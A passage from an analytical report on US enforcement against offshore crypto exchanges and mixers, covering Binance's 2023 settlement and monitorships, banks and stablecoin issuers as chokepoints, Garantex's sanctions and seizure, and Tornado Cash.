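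Zhao pleaded guilty to failing to maintain an effective anti-money-laundering programme, much as BitMEX's founders had. He resigned as chief executive, and Binance agreed to keep him out of its management until three years after a monitor was appointed. He owed the CFTC $150 million, and prosecutors agreed to count $50 million of that as his criminal fine. He faced up to ten years in prison. Prosecutors asked for three, and Judge Richard Jones sentenced him to four months in April 2024.

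### Leaving the American market under supervision

FinCEN said the settlement would ensure Binance's "complete exit" from the United States. Binance.US, which was legally separate, could stay.

Within 90 days of hiring the Treasury's monitor, Binance had to review the users whom FinCEN had identified as having American ties, along with its 35 highest-earning customers. It then had to remove the Americans it found and give FinCEN a certificate signed by its chief compliance officer. It must repeat the review every year of the monitorship. The CFTC required a similar review of the top 35 customers, using a checklist for establishing a business's true nationality. It also required everyone trading through a sub-account to pass Binance's KYC checks.

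These reviews focus on the customers Binance's staff had most reason to protect. They provide much less information about Americans with small accounts, who may still get onto the exchange with borrowed documents.

Binance accepted two monitors. A monitor is an outside supervisor, typically a law or consulting firm, that the company pays and that reports to the government. The Justice Department's monitor was to check compliance with the plea for three years. According to the Treasury announcement on the IRS website, the Treasury's monitor was to serve for five years, with access to Binance's books, records and systems, and report to FinCEN, OFAC and the CFTC.

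Binance could propose candidates for the Treasury's monitor, but FinCEN made the choice. The chosen firm could not work for Binance for two years after its term, which made the firm less likely to go easy on Binance to win later business. FinCEN also required an outside consultant to search five years of transactions for suspicious activity, because Binance had never reported any. Another consultant would examine the compliance programme, including whether the chief executive's office or the VIP team could overrule compliance staff.

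The settlement gave American agencies access that they had lacked with BTC-e. Binance accepted the continuing jurisdiction of American courts and gave up the right to contest it. If FinCEN decides that Binance has broken its undertakings, Binance must pay the suspended $150 million within ten days of written notice. For a serious breach, OFAC can seek a further penalty up to the legal maximum, which it put at $592 billion. No company could pay that much, so the maximum barely limits the penalty OFAC can choose.

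Monitors report to the agencies, so the public learns little about what they find. They also can't punish anyone themselves, and an agency that loses interest can ignore their reports or end their term early.

### Why Binance submitted

Zhao could have stayed in the United Arab Emirates, which has no extradition treaty with the United States, but he would have risked arrest whenever he visited a country that has one, as Vinnik was arrested in Greece. Zhao had understood this danger since at least June 2019, when he summarised the American position to a colleague as "if our citizens use your services we can arrest/catch you". American Banker's *Binance and CEO plead guilty, agree to pay billions in fines* reports that, at his plea hearing, he said he had been "a little bit scared" to come.

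The company was also less offshore than its corporate structure suggested. More than 100 of its employees worked in the United States, including several senior executives. An American financial firm issued Binance's dollar stablecoin, which had over $23 billion in circulation in November 2022, until a New York regulator ordered the firm to stop. Binance also needed banks. In 2018 its compliance officer told a colleague that it could not serve Iranians openly because this would affect its banking relationships, and he misled one financial institution about Binance's controls.

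Above all, Binance was worth saving. By the end of 2022 it claimed more than 120 million users. A long criminal case might have scared off its banks and set off a rush of withdrawals like the one that brought down its large rival FTX in November 2022. The Los Angeles Times' *CEO of world's largest crypto exchange pleads guilty* (2023) describes the deal as "designed to keep the company operating".

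Even so, the plea affected Binance.US, which held state licences. Some state regulators decided that Zhao was no longer fit to own more than 10% of it, according to the Idaho Department of Finance's *BAM Trading Services Inc DBA Binance.US Agreement Enforcement Action* (2023).

### Did breaking the law pay?

A company that cares only about money will break a rule when the gain, *G*, is greater than the penalty, *F*, multiplied by the chance of having to pay it, *p*. It breaks even when *p* equals *G* divided by *F*.

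Binance collected $1.612 billion in fees from Americans and paid $4.316 billion. If its managers had known these figures in advance, they would have expected to profit from breaking the law as long as they put the chance of paying below about 37%. With the CFTC's lower figure of $1.35 billion for American fees, the break-even chance falls to 31%.

Three adjustments matter:

1. **Delay.** Binance earned the fees years before it paid. If the average gap was four years and the company valued money at 10% a year, the penalty was worth about $2.9 billion to it when it was earning the fees. The break-even chance rises to 55%.
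2. **Costs.** Fees are not all profit. If serving Americans used up a quarter of the fees, the gain was $1.2 billion and the break-even chance, before any allowance for delay, was 28%.
3. **Growth.** American liquidity attracted customers elsewhere, and the fees from Americans leave those customers out.

The growth adjustment could be the largest. If Americans brought in 15% to 20% of all fees throughout, Binance earned roughly $6.4 billion to $9.1 billion from everyone else. The penalty exceeded the American fees by $2.7 billion. Breaking the law would therefore have been profitable, even if the penalty had been certain, if American liquidity generated more than 30% to 42% of the other revenue, depending on the American share of fees. Nobody has measured how much it generated, and I would not put much weight on the exact range, but Zhao's own explanation of Binance's growth makes a share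 that large seem possible.

The sanctions violations were much less worth the risk. Binance earned a few hundred thousand dollars from trades that cost it $898.6 million, so blocking trades between Iranian and American customers would have been worthwhile even if the chance of a penalty had been below 0.1%. Binance probably didn't block them because effective checks would also have revealed its American customers.

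None of these sums include Zhao's time in prison or his loss of control over the company.

### KuCoin and OKX

Two more large exchanges pleaded guilty in early 2025 to running unlicensed money-transmitting businesses. KuCoin, which had about 1.5 million American users, did so in January. It agreed to forfeit $184.5 million, the amount prosecutors said it had earned from those users, and to pay a fine of $112.9 million. Its two founders gave up their management roles and avoided convictions through deferred prosecution agreements. OKX, whose staff had coached Americans to give false information, pleaded guilty in February and agreed to forfeit $420.3 million and pay a fine of $84.4 million. OKX said the forfeited money was fees from American customers, mostly from a small number of institutions.

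Binance's conduct was therefore fairly typical of large offshore exchanges. Its penalty was not, even relative to its American revenue.

| Exchange | Fees from Americans | Penalty | Penalty divided by fees | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binance | $1,612 million | $4,316 million | 2.7 | 37% |
| KuCoin | $184.5 million | $297.4 million | 1.6 | 62% |
| OKX | about $420 million | $504.7 million | 1.2 | 83% |
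| BitMEX | about $143 million (estimate) | $130 million, including its founders' penalties | 0.9 | over 100% |

The Iranian trades explain part of the difference. Without that forfeiture, Binance would have paid 2.1 times its American fees, still the highest ratio of the four. At OKX's ratio, an exchange would have expected to come out ahead on average unless it thought the chance of a penalty was above 83%.

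KuCoin and OKX also got lighter supervision than Binance, which had to accept a five-year Treasury monitorship. The *External Compliance Consultant Framework* (2025) attached to KuCoin's plea requires the exchange to leave the American market completely for at least two years and to hire a consultant to test whether it blocks American users. OKX agreed to a consultant as well.

### After the settlement

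The SEC did not join the 2023 settlement. It had sued Binance, Binance.US's operator and Zhao in June that year, mainly for selling unregistered securities. It dropped the case in May 2025 and cannot bring the same claims again. The dismissal reflected a policy change under new leadership, so it is not evidence that Binance had reformed.

President Trump pardoned Zhao in October 2025, after Zhao had served his sentence. The pardon did not cover Binance, whose guilty plea still stood, and the CFTC's civil order still barred Zhao from the company's board. Trump had pardoned BitMEX's founders seven months earlier, so the founders of the two best-known offshore exchanges to face American charges had now all been pardoned.

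Under their original terms, the monitorships would outlast these changes, with the Justice Department's running until at least early 2027 and the Treasury's until about 2029. In September 2025 Bloomberg reported that Binance was negotiating an early end to the Justice Department's monitorship. Law360's *Dems Press Treasury, DOJ On Binance Sanctions Compliance* reports that in June 2026 a group of Senate Democrats led by Adam Schiff pressed both departments for updates on their oversight of Binance, which suggests that even senators could not easily tell what the supervision was achieving.

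The most serious evidence that Binance failed to comply involves Iran. In September 2026, news outlets reported that the Justice Department was investigating whether Binance had violated sanctions by failing to stop certain trades. A spokesman told McKay (2026, *Feds Reportedly Investigating Crypto Titan Binance Over Iran Sanctions*) that Binance had a "zero-tolerance policy for sanctions violations" and cooperated fully with law enforcement.

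The head of the department's Criminal Division confirmed to Bloomberg in October that the inquiry was continuing. The department was also reviewing whether Binance had complied with the 2023 settlement, according to FintecDaily's summary of Bloomberg's report, *币安遭美国审查是否违反和解协议 或面临巨额罚款* (2026). Manhattan prosecutors had asked to confiscate $61 million from Binance that they said came from black-market sales of Iranian oil. They had not accused the company or its employees of wrongdoing, and the investigation could end without charges. Binance said it was continuing to strengthen its controls and would cooperate. An exchange of its size will handle some illegal money even with good controls, so the $61 million matters less than whether Binance ignored warnings about it.

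Two other reports raise doubts about how quickly Binance acts. PYMNTS's *Binance Law Enforcement Cooperation Policy Frustrates Police* (2026), citing the New York Times, reports that a change in Binance's policy on cooperating with police frustrated them. International Business Times' *Binance Delayed Firing Executive Flagged in Federal Drug Trafficking Investigations* (2026) reports that company records showed Binance had known of some suspicious transfers before it dismissed an executive and referred its findings to the Justice Department. The referral was late, but it is an improvement on the years in which Binance reported nothing.

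These reports are about Iranian money, suspected drug money and help for the police. They don't show that large American traders have returned to Binance.com, the problem the customer reviews addressed most directly. Binance has certified that it closed or restricted the accounts of three American trading firms named in the CFTC's case, but no published count shows how many Americans left or where they went. Binance still claims to be the world's largest exchange by users and trading volume. The settlement depended on Zhao and his company valuing freedom to travel and do business more than independence from American courts. Its lasting effect depends on officials being willing to act on what the monitors find.

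## Banks and stablecoin issuers as points of control

American agencies reached BitMEX and Binance largely through the people who ran them. They can also put pressure on the companies an exchange depends on, especially its banks, because a foreign bank that handles dollars usually relies on a US bank. Stablecoins made exchanges much less dependent on banks, but stablecoin issuers later became useful to the authorities as well.

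### How dollars reach an offshore exchange

Suppose a customer in Chicago wants to send $10,000 to an exchange that banks in Taiwan. The Taiwanese bank has no account at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, so it keeps its dollars at an American bank, known as its correspondent. The payment takes five steps:

1. The customer orders a wire transfer, and her bank deducts $10,000 from her account.
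2. Her bank pays the correspondent through an American settlement system such as Fedwire, which the Federal Reserve runs.
3. The correspondent adds $10,000 to the Taiwanese bank's account and notifies it, usually over SWIFT, a messaging network for banks.
4. The Taiwanese bank adds $10,000 to the exchange's account.
5. The exchange adds $10,000 to the customer's trading balance.

A withdrawal runs the other way. SWIFT carries only messages, and the dollars move as changes in balances on the books of American banks. The correspondent can normally see the sender and the recipient, and it can refuse the payment. An American bank can therefore cut the exchange off from dollar transfers without having a contract with it. The Taiwanese bank is unlikely to contest a refusal on the exchange's behalf, because it needs the correspondent to serve all its other customers.

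### When an intermediary is a chokepoint

A company can serve as a chokepoint only if it is hard to replace, has staff or property in the regulator's territory, and has more to lose by keeping the customer than by dropping it.

Banks usually meet the last condition easily. If a bank earns $500,000 a year from an exchange and sees a 1% chance each year that the account will lead to a $100 million penalty, the expected penalty is $1 million a year. The bank should therefore close the account even though it thinks the exchange will almost certainly cause no trouble, and the regulator doesn't have to prove anything or even give an order.

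The supply of substitutes is harder to judge in advance. A service that loses a large bank may find a small one, or a payment company that checks its customers less closely.

### Online poker

The United States had already tried payment blocking against offshore poker sites. In 2006 Congress barred gambling businesses from knowingly accepting most payments for unlawful online bets, and regulators later required banks to have procedures for blocking those payments. PartyGaming, which answered to shareholders on the London Stock Exchange, left the American market. PokerStars and Full Tilt Poker stayed and took over much of its business.

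Prosecutors said the remaining sites disguised deposits as payments to invented online shops selling goods such as jewellery and golf balls. When banks noticed, the sites' payment agents looked for small banks that needed money. According to the indictment, a part-owner of a small bank in Utah agreed to process poker payments in return for a $10 million investment in the bank.

On April 15, 2011, federal prosecutors in Manhattan announced charges against 11 people, seized five web addresses and obtained orders restraining about 75 bank accounts. The poker sites PokerStars and Full Tilt soon stopped letting Americans play for money. In 2012 PokerStars agreed to forfeit $547 million and provide another $184 million to repay Full Tilt's foreign customers.

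Full Tilt could not repay its players itself, because it owed them about $390 million and had about $60 million in the bank. Payment blocking had contributed to the shortfall, because Full Tilt had credited players with about $130 million in deposits that it could not collect from their bank accounts. It had also paid its owners hundreds of millions of dollars.

The 2011 action combined frozen accounts with arrests and seized web addresses, so its success is weak evidence of what payment blocking can do alone. During the previous five years, which are a better test, payment blocking removed a company that cared about its legal position and left the market to companies willing to disguise their payments.

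Some states soon legalised online poker. In December 2011 the Justice Department published an opinion that a 1961 law against betting by wire covered only sports, which removed one obstacle to state licences. Licensed sites opened in Nevada, Delaware and New Jersey in 2013, and PokerStars returned through New Jersey in 2016. Smaller offshore sites continued to serve Americans, and several later took deposits in bitcoin, which banks could not block.

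### Bitfinex and Tether

Bitfinex is a crypto exchange owned through companies in the British Virgin Islands. It shares owners and managers with Tether, which issues a dollar stablecoin of the same name. Tether promised to hold one dollar for every token and to redeem tokens at that price.

In *Affirmation of Stuart Hoegner* (2019), the companies' general counsel told a New York court that they had banked in Taiwan from about 2015. In March 2017 Wells Fargo, the Taiwanese banks' American correspondent, stopped handling wires from the companies' accounts to their customers. CoinDesk's *Bitfinex Sues Wells Fargo Over Bank Transfer Freeze* (2017) names four affected Taiwanese banks. The block applied only to outgoing payments, according to American Banker's *Banks still spooked by bitcoin Wells lawsuit shows*. In that article, the head of a crypto advocacy group said that an exchange unable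 to move its American customers' dollars was "out of business". The companies sued Wells Fargo in April and dropped the case within days.

Bitfinex stayed in business. Phil Potter, one of its executives, said around that time that the exchange had always got around banking problems by opening new accounts or using a new company, which he called "cat and mouse tricks" (quoted in Gerard, *Bitfinex’s banking problems solved*). Bitfinex found a bank in Puerto Rico in June 2017 and opened an account in Poland that November. Later it reportedly used an HSBC account in another company's name (Finance Magnates, *Bitfinex Stops Accepting Fiat Deposits as More Banks Cut Ties*).

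New York's attorney general found that Tether had no access to banking anywhere in the world for several months in 2017, Banking Dive reported. Yet the number of tethers in circulation grew from 50 million in March to about 442 million in mid-September, according to ACAMS's *New York Settlement Outlines Cryptocurrency's Early Banking Odyssey*. Tether's general counsel held up to $61.5 million of the company's money in a trust account in Canada, and Bitfinex held another $382 million in its own account. Together, these sums roughly equal the number of tethers in circulation, so the dollars may all have existed, but most were mixed with Bitfinex's money.

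Demand for tethers grew partly because they could replace a bank account. A trader could buy tethers once and move them between exchanges without another wire transfer. Crypto prices also rose steeply in 2017, so demand would probably have grown even if Wells Fargo had kept processing the wires.

Bitfinex replaced ordinary banking with a much riskier substitute. By mid-2018 it had placed about $1 billion, which ACAMS puts at more than 80% of its customers' deposits, with Crypto Capital, a Panamanian payment company. Hoegner disputed that Crypto Capital held almost all of Bitfinex's money. Crypto Capital then told Bitfinex that authorities in Poland and Portugal had frozen more than $500 million, and stopped returning the money. To pay its customers, Bitfinex secretly took hundreds of millions of dollars from Tether's reserves, an arrangement the companies later turned into a credit line of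 up to $900 million. The attorney general traced this liquidity crisis to the correspondent bank's decision, according to the law firm Orrick (2021).

When the attorney general made the transfers public in April 2019, Tether had cash and short-term securities worth about 74% of the tokens in circulation. Its customers were less alarmed than one might expect, and the token fell only to 99 cents.

In February 2021 Bitfinex, which had by then repaid Tether, and Tether settled with New York for $18.5 million without admitting wrongdoing. They agreed to stop dealing with New Yorkers and to publish what backed Tether's token. That October the CFTC (2021) fined Tether $41 million after finding that it had held enough ordinary currency to back its tokens on only 27.6% of the days in a 26-month sample.

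The CFTC also fined Bitfinex $1.5 million for offering illegal leveraged trades to Americans. The trades continued until at least the end of 2018, more than two years after the agency first ordered Bitfinex to stop and 21 months after Wells Fargo acted. Losing its correspondent bank had made Bitfinex a riskier place to keep money without driving it out of the American market.

### Silvergate and Signature

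By 2022 much of the American crypto industry relied on two banks, Silvergate in California and Signature in New York. Each ran a network that let its customers pay one another in dollars at any hour, including weekends, when crypto markets are open and ordinary wire systems are closed. A customer gained little by moving to a bank whose network none of its trading partners used, so these banks were much harder to replace than an ordinary correspondent bank.

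Both closed within a week in March 2023. Many people in crypto blamed regulators, while the regulators pointed to bank runs.

After the exchange FTX, a Silvergate customer, collapsed in November 2022, crypto companies withdrew about $8 billion from the bank, two-thirds of their deposits there. Silvergate sold bonds at a loss of more than $700 million to pay them, and on March 8, 2023, it announced that it would wind down. The Federal Reserve's inspector general counted the bank's concentration in crypto depositors among the causes (Federal Reserve OIG, 2023). American Banker's *Fed OIG highlights shortcomings in Fed's oversight of Silvergate Bank* reports that the inspector general thought the Federal Reserve had acted too slowly, which is nearly the opposite of the industry's complaint.

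Silvergate's parent company gave a different account when it filed for bankruptcy in 2024. It said that the bank had stabilised after the run and could have continued, but that supervisors' growing hostility to banks with mostly crypto customers had made its business unworkable. The company had an obvious interest in blaming someone else, but the two explanations are compatible. The run came before the main federal warning about crypto-focused banks, issued in January 2023, so the warning cannot have caused it, though supervisory pressure could help explain why Silvergate closed completely instead of carrying on as a smaller bank.

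The case that regulators targeted Signature because of crypto is weaker. Only about a fifth of its deposits came from crypto companies. On March 10, the day Silicon Valley Bank failed, customers withdrew roughly $18.6 billion, a fifth of all deposits, in a few hours. New York's Department of Financial Services closed the bank two days later. Barney Frank, a Signature director and former congressman who co-wrote the main banking law passed after the 2008 crisis, said regulators wanted to send an anti-crypto message. The department replied that the closure had nothing to do with crypto and that Signature could not produce reliable figures about its condition. The FDIC, the federal deposit insurer, later blamed poor management and heavy reliance on uninsured deposits.

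The bank closures may have helped Tether, the offshore stablecoin, most. Circle, the American issuer of Tether's main rival, USDC, had $3.3 billion of its reserves at Silicon Valley Bank, and USDC briefly fell below 90 cents. Between early March and June, the value of USDC in circulation fell from about $43 billion to under $30 billion, while that of Tether rose from about $71 billion to $83 billion.

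### Pressure on banks without a hearing

A bank can generally close a company's account without giving a reason. If it does so because a supervisor has privately expressed concern, the company has no order to challenge in court and may never learn of the conversation. Crypto companies say this happened to many lawful businesses in 2022 and 2023. They call it "Operation Choke Point 2.0", after a Justice Department programme that began in 2013 and pressured banks that processed payments for payday lenders and other disfavoured businesses.

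A lawsuit backed by the American exchange Coinbase led the FDIC to release about two dozen letters it had sent to banks in 2022 and 2023. In many of them, the agency asked a bank to pause its crypto plans or not to expand them while it reviewed the risks. The FDIC's inspector general had already criticised the agency in 2023 for failing to tell banks when such reviews would end. In February 2025, under new leadership, the agency released 175 more documents. Its acting chairman, Travis Hill, said banks interested in crypto had almost always met resistance, including months of silence.

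Most of the first batch of letters dealt with products that banks wanted to offer, such as bitcoin purchases through the bank's app. The letters are clear evidence of informal obstruction, but weaker evidence that the FDIC told banks to close crypto companies' accounts.

Bank supervisors can fairly reply that, in the January 2023 warning, three federal agencies said banks were "neither prohibited nor discouraged" from serving any lawful class of customer. The agencies said they worried that crypto customers could withdraw their deposits all at once, as they had just done at Silvergate. Supervisors also have a reason to keep their doubts about a bank secret, since publishing them could start a run. But this secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to tell a warning about a bank's finances from a hint that it should drop a customer.

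President Trump sided with the crypto industry in an August 2025 executive order on fair banking. He told regulators to remove "reputation risk" from their guidance and to look for banks that had turned away customers over their politics, religion or lawful business. That December, a national bank regulator reported that the nine largest national banks had restricted some lawful industries between 2020 and 2023, including crypto, though the banks had often cited the risk of financial crime as their reason for restricting crypto.

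The order therefore removes the vaguest reason for refusing an exchange, but a bank can still refuse for the most common one, which is that checking the exchange's customers costs more than the account earns. Courts also offer only limited protection. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a regulator may not coerce companies into dropping a client to punish the client's speech, but an exchange that has lost its bank would usually struggle to show that speech was the reason.

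### How stablecoin issuers became a chokepoint

A stablecoin exists as an entry in a program on a blockchain, a shared public ledger. Unlike Bitcoin, which has no issuer, the largest stablecoins have issuers that can use this program to block an address, so that its owner still has the tokens but cannot move them. These issuers can often also destroy the tokens and issue new ones to a victim or a government.

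In June 2025 the Justice Department went to court to confiscate more than $225 million in crypto linked to investment scams. Arnold & Porter's *Sea Change or Same as It Ever Was?* (2026) reports that the case needed close cooperation from stablecoin issuers and exchanges. In March 2025 the stablecoin issuer Tether had frozen tokens held by the Russian exchange Garantex.

Tether has much more to lose now than in 2017. It keeps most of its reserves in US government debt, worth over $100 billion, and a New York financial firm holds much of that debt, so an American order could damage Tether more than losing any one exchange would. Freezing tethers still has limits, because a holder who expects a freeze can swap them for bitcoin in minutes.

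A government can also stop an issuer from creating tokens, as New York did with BUSD, a dollar stablecoin that Paxos, a New York trust company, issued under Binance's name. On February 13, 2023, when about $16 billion of BUSD was in circulation, the state's Department of Financial Services ordered Paxos to stop creating it, citing unresolved problems in how Paxos oversaw its relationship with Binance. Paxos complied and continued to redeem existing tokens, and Binance ended its support for BUSD that December. In August 2025, Paxos agreed to pay a $26.5 million penalty and spend $22 million on better controls.

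The order ended BUSD without a trial, and the regulator didn't need any power over Binance. It affected Binance much less, because the exchange promoted other stablecoins, including a new one from a Hong Kong company, and remained the world's largest. Paxos was in New York and could have lost its licence if it refused to comply, but Binance could replace Paxos with other issuers.

### What the GENIUS Act asks of foreign issuers

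Congress tried to limit such substitutes in the GENIUS Act, which President Trump signed on July 18, 2025. It takes effect by January 18, 2027 at the latest. Regulators had until July 2026 to write the detailed rules, which Arnold & Porter described in March as still unfinished. To have its stablecoin sold in the United States under the Act's foreign-issuer exception, a foreign company must:

- come from a country whose stablecoin rules the Treasury judges comparable to American ones, and which is not under comprehensive US sanctions or listed as a major money-laundering concern
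- register with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a federal bank regulator
- keep enough reserves in American financial institutions to pay its American customers, unless an agreement with its home country says otherwise
- be technically able to freeze tokens, and do so when it receives a lawful American order.

The Act relies on exchanges to enforce much of this. From July 2028, crypto platforms may offer people in the United States only stablecoins whose issuers qualify. The duty to obey freezing orders starts earlier, when the Act takes effect. If a foreign issuer defies one, the Treasury can name it publicly and require platforms to stop trading its token in the United States. A platform that knowingly continues risks a penalty of up to $100,000 a day. The issuer risks up to $1 million a day, and even if it never pays, Coinbase can still refuse to list its token.

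The Act does not cover direct transfers between individuals without an intermediary, and it does not stop an offshore exchange from offering an unapproved stablecoin to customers outside the United States. In September 2025 Tether announced a separate token for the American market, to be issued through an American bank. Binance made a similar split when it launched Binance.US, but a stablecoin issuer will find it harder to control who ends up holding its main token.

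### Banks and licensed exchanges as gatekeepers

Other governments rely on the same entry and exit points. In its March 2026 study, FATF recommends that banks and licensed crypto firms assess their exposure to unlicensed offshore providers and refuse to do business with those providers. In *Towards a Global Anti-Money Laundering Law for Crypto-Assets*, Patti similarly argues for focusing on exchanges, the main places where people convert crypto into ordinary money and back, rather than regulating everyone who uses decentralised software.

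An offshore exchange can get around a refusal by opening accounts at a licensed firm while posing as private individuals, a practice FATF describes. In an Estonian case, the supposed individuals traded with machine-like frequency and used email addresses containing the name of a trading platform. The licensed firm accepted them as ordinary customers anyway, and later lost its licence.

Gatekeepers can also supply information to the authorities. New Zealand identified 20 offshore providers in 2025, partly from banks' reports of suspicious transactions, and wrote to all of them. According to FATF, twelve argued that New Zealand's rules did not apply to them because they had no physical presence there. In India, a licensed exchange's report exposed a Caribbean gambling site that was converting crypto for Indian customers, and the authorities blocked access to it.

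India also shows how easily customers can leave the regulated market. In 2022 it introduced a 1% tax on crypto transfers, typically collected by Indian exchanges, and a significant share of trading moved to unregistered offshore platforms. Those platforms could still take deposits through Indian payment systems, so the gatekeepers had either not recognised them or not refused them. Nigeria once barred banks from serving crypto firms, which pushed users offshore. It now lets banks serve licensed crypto firms but not unlicensed offshore ones. This gives customers a legal alternative, but FATF offers no figures on how many have returned.

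Control through banks and stablecoin issuers depended on exchanges having no adequate substitute beyond the regulator's reach.

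## Garantex and Tornado Cash: a protected operator and software with no operator

The owners of BitMEX and Binance eventually faced American courts, partly because they had too much to lose by staying away. Garantex and Tornado Cash were harder targets. Garantex was a crypto exchange in Moscow, and Russia was not going to hand over the people who ran it. Tornado Cash was a set of programs on the Ethereum blockchain that hid where people's money came from, and its developers had given up the ability to change it or switch it off. Both kept working after OFAC sanctioned them in 2022.

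### Garantex under sanctions

Garantex opened in 2019 through an Estonian company. Estonia withdrew its licence in February 2022, which made little difference because the business was in Moscow. On April 5, OFAC sanctioned the exchange for handling money from ransomware gangs and online drug markets. The sanctions froze anything Garantex owned in the United States and barred Americans from dealing with it.

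The next day Aleksej Besciokov, who ran Garantex's technical systems, told a server company that he could no longer use American providers. But he kept renting servers from one and paid for them through an American payment company, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2025). Garantex also kept advertising on an American video site.

Garantex's bigger problem was that other exchanges could recognise its blockchain addresses and refuse transfers from them. From early 2023 it moved its tethers to new addresses every day, so any list of its addresses was soon out of date. It also posted a video showing customers how to send money to a stricter exchange through a third party.

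Garantex had no service for spotting suspicious transactions for about 14 months after the sanctions. This made little difference, because over the previous three years Garantex had rejected only 247 of the about 15,000 deposits to which its supplier had given the highest possible risk score. Some of its customer accounts were registered to "Drug", "hacker" and "taliban".

Garantex handled at least $96 billion in crypto between April 2019 and March 2025. The blockchain analysis firm Elliptic estimated that the exchange had handled more than $60 billion since the sanctions. If the two figures are comparable, Garantex averaged about $1 billion a month before the sanctions and $1.7 billion a month afterwards.

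Garantex might have grown even faster without the sanctions. Western governments cut several large Russian banks off from SWIFT in March 2022, and Visa and Mastercard suspended their Russian operations, so demand for another way to move money abroad probably rose sharply. But the sanctions didn't shut Garantex down or even make it shrink.

Russia seems to have protected Garantex fairly passively at this stage. Its constitution forbids extraditing Russian citizens, and its government did not want to enforce American sanctions. Russian police did ask Garantex about an account belonging to its co-founder, Aleksandr Mira Serda. Garantex gave them incomplete records and falsely said that nobody had verified the account.

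### The March 2025 seizure

American authorities eventually reached Garantex through equipment and assets outside Russia. On March 6, 2025, the US Secret Service seized three of its web addresses, while German and Finnish police seized servers. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Garantex Cryptocurrency Exchange Disrupted in International Operation* adds that American investigators already had earlier copies of the servers, including customer and accounting databases. The European Union had sanctioned Garantex the week before, as Axios' *U.S. seizes Russian crypto exchange popular with cybercriminals* (2025) reports.

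The stablecoin freeze probably did the most immediate damage. Garantex said Tether had blocked wallets holding more than 2.5 billion roubles, roughly $28 million, forcing it to suspend all services, including withdrawals. Its website showed the Secret Service's notice only later, according to Interfax-Ukraine. The Justice Department thanked Tether for its help and said American authorities had frozen over $26 million. Most of this was probably the same money.

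The $26 million frozen equals about half a day of Garantex's average volume since the sanctions. The freeze was more serious than this comparison suggests, because an exchange holds only a fraction of what passes through it, but the sum was still small relative to that volume.

Besciokov had left Russia and was on holiday with his family in India when police there arrested him on March 11, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2025). The United States later offered up to $5 million for information leading to the arrest or conviction of Mira Serda, a Russian whom prosecutors described as living in the United Arab Emirates.

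### Grinex

Garantex moved its customers and funds to a new exchange, Grinex, according to OFAC findings summarized by the law firm Willkie (2025). Grinex's owners had registered its Kyrgyz company in December 2024, three months before the seizure, so Garantex's managers seem to have prepared for it.

Garantex customers whose money was stuck got some of it back in A7A5, a stablecoin tied to the rouble. The US could make Tether freeze dollar tokens, but A7A5's issuer, the Kyrgyz company Old Vector, had no comparable reason to obey a US order. Digital Money Box's *US Treasury Doubles Down, Hits Crypto Exchange Garantex with Second Sanction* reports that the token was tied to a Russian firm, A7, which US officials linked to the fugitive Moldovan businessman Ilan Shor and to Promsvyazbank. The Russian state owns that bank, so the customers ended up with a token much closer to the Russian government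 than Garantex had been.

Digital Money Box, citing a crypto news site, reports that A7A5 transactions on Grinex had reached $9.3 billion by late June 2025. Over about four months, that comes to $2.3 billion a month, more than Garantex's average. This doesn't show that the business had grown, because the figure covers a single token and a few traders can create a large volume by passing the same money back and forth. Still, such a large volume makes it hard to believe that the seizure ended much of the activity.

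OFAC sanctioned Grinex on August 14, 2025, and sanctioned Garantex again, this time under its cybercrime powers. It also sanctioned three Garantex executives and six companies in Russia and Kyrgyzstan, according to Mayer Brown's *Russia Ukraine Sanctions Update Month of August 2025* (2025). Digital Policy Alert's *Department of the Treasury imposed sanctions on Garantex* attributes the second listing to more than $100 million in transactions linked to ransomware and other cybercrime since 2019. That is about 0.1% of what Garantex handled. The real share was surely higher, because investigators trace only some criminal money, but most of Garantex's customers probably used it for more ordinary purposes, such as paying foreign suppliers.

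The 2022 sanctions inconvenienced Garantex but did not shrink it. The 2025 seizure ended the exchange under that name, froze about $26 million, put one manager in custody and gave investigators its customer records. Customers lost access to their money for days or weeks. Much of the trading then moved to Grinex, though nobody has published a reliable count of the customers who moved.

### How Tornado Cash worked

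Anyone can read the history of an Ethereum address. An employer who pays a salary to an address can see what the employee buys from it, and investigators can follow stolen money sent to one. A mixer breaks the trail by combining many people's money.

Older mixers had operators who took customers' coins and sent back different ones. Roman Sterlingov, who ran a mixer called Bitcoin Fog, was sentenced to twelve and a half years in prison. An appeals court upheld his conviction in September 2026, finding that the blockchain evidence linking him to the service was reliable enough (Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction*).

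Tornado Cash replaced the operator with smart contracts, programs that the computers on the Ethereum network run automatically. It worked roughly like this:

1. A user sent a fixed amount, such as 10 ether, to a pool, along with a scrambled version of a secret number.
2. Other users deposited the same amount in the same pool.
3. Later, from a new address, the user submitted a mathematical proof of knowing one of the secrets, without revealing which.
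4. The program checked the proof, paid out 10 ether and recorded that nobody could use that secret again.

If the pool held 500 deposits, an observer with no other information had a 1 in 500 chance of matching a withdrawal to its deposit. In practice the observer's odds were often better, because people withdrew too soon or reused an old address.

Three developers, Roman Storm, Roman Semenov and Alexey Pertsev, launched Tornado Cash in 2019. At first they could update the pools, but in May 2020 they permanently gave up that power. After that, nobody could alter the programs, block a user or return a deposit. Thousands of computers around the world held copies of the programs, and the developers could not recall them, just as an AI company cannot recall an open-weight model that people have downloaded.

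Holders of a token called TORN could still vote on related matters, such as how to spend the project's funds. In May 2023 an attacker gained control of the voting system and could take tokens that voters had locked in it, but not the money in the pools.

Volovelsky and Shlomo Agon argue in *Decentralized Autonomous Organizations and the Anti-Money Laundering Challenge* that money-laundering law assumes an identifiable intermediary that can check customers and answer to a regulator. Decentralised autonomous organisations govern themselves by token votes. Volovelsky and Shlomo Agon count about 50,000 of them, which together hold more than $30 billion in assets, and say their structure makes it hard for any one country to assert jurisdiction.

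That is right about the pools, but regulators can sometimes act against the people around them. In 2022 the CFTC sued one such organisation, Ooki DAO, after its founders had handed a trading platform over to token holders. The agency delivered the lawsuit through the website's help chat and an online forum. Nobody defended the case, and in 2023 a court treated the voting token holders as an association, imposed a $643,542 penalty and ordered the website to close.

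### Sanctions on a program

OFAC sanctioned Tornado Cash on August 8, 2022. It said people had used the mixer to launder more than $7 billion since 2019, including $455 million stolen by the Lazarus Group, hackers working for North Korea. The $7 billion was close to everything that had gone through the mixer, so it included money from people who only wanted privacy, such as Ethereum's co-founder Vitalik Buterin, who said he had used Tornado Cash to donate to Ukraine.

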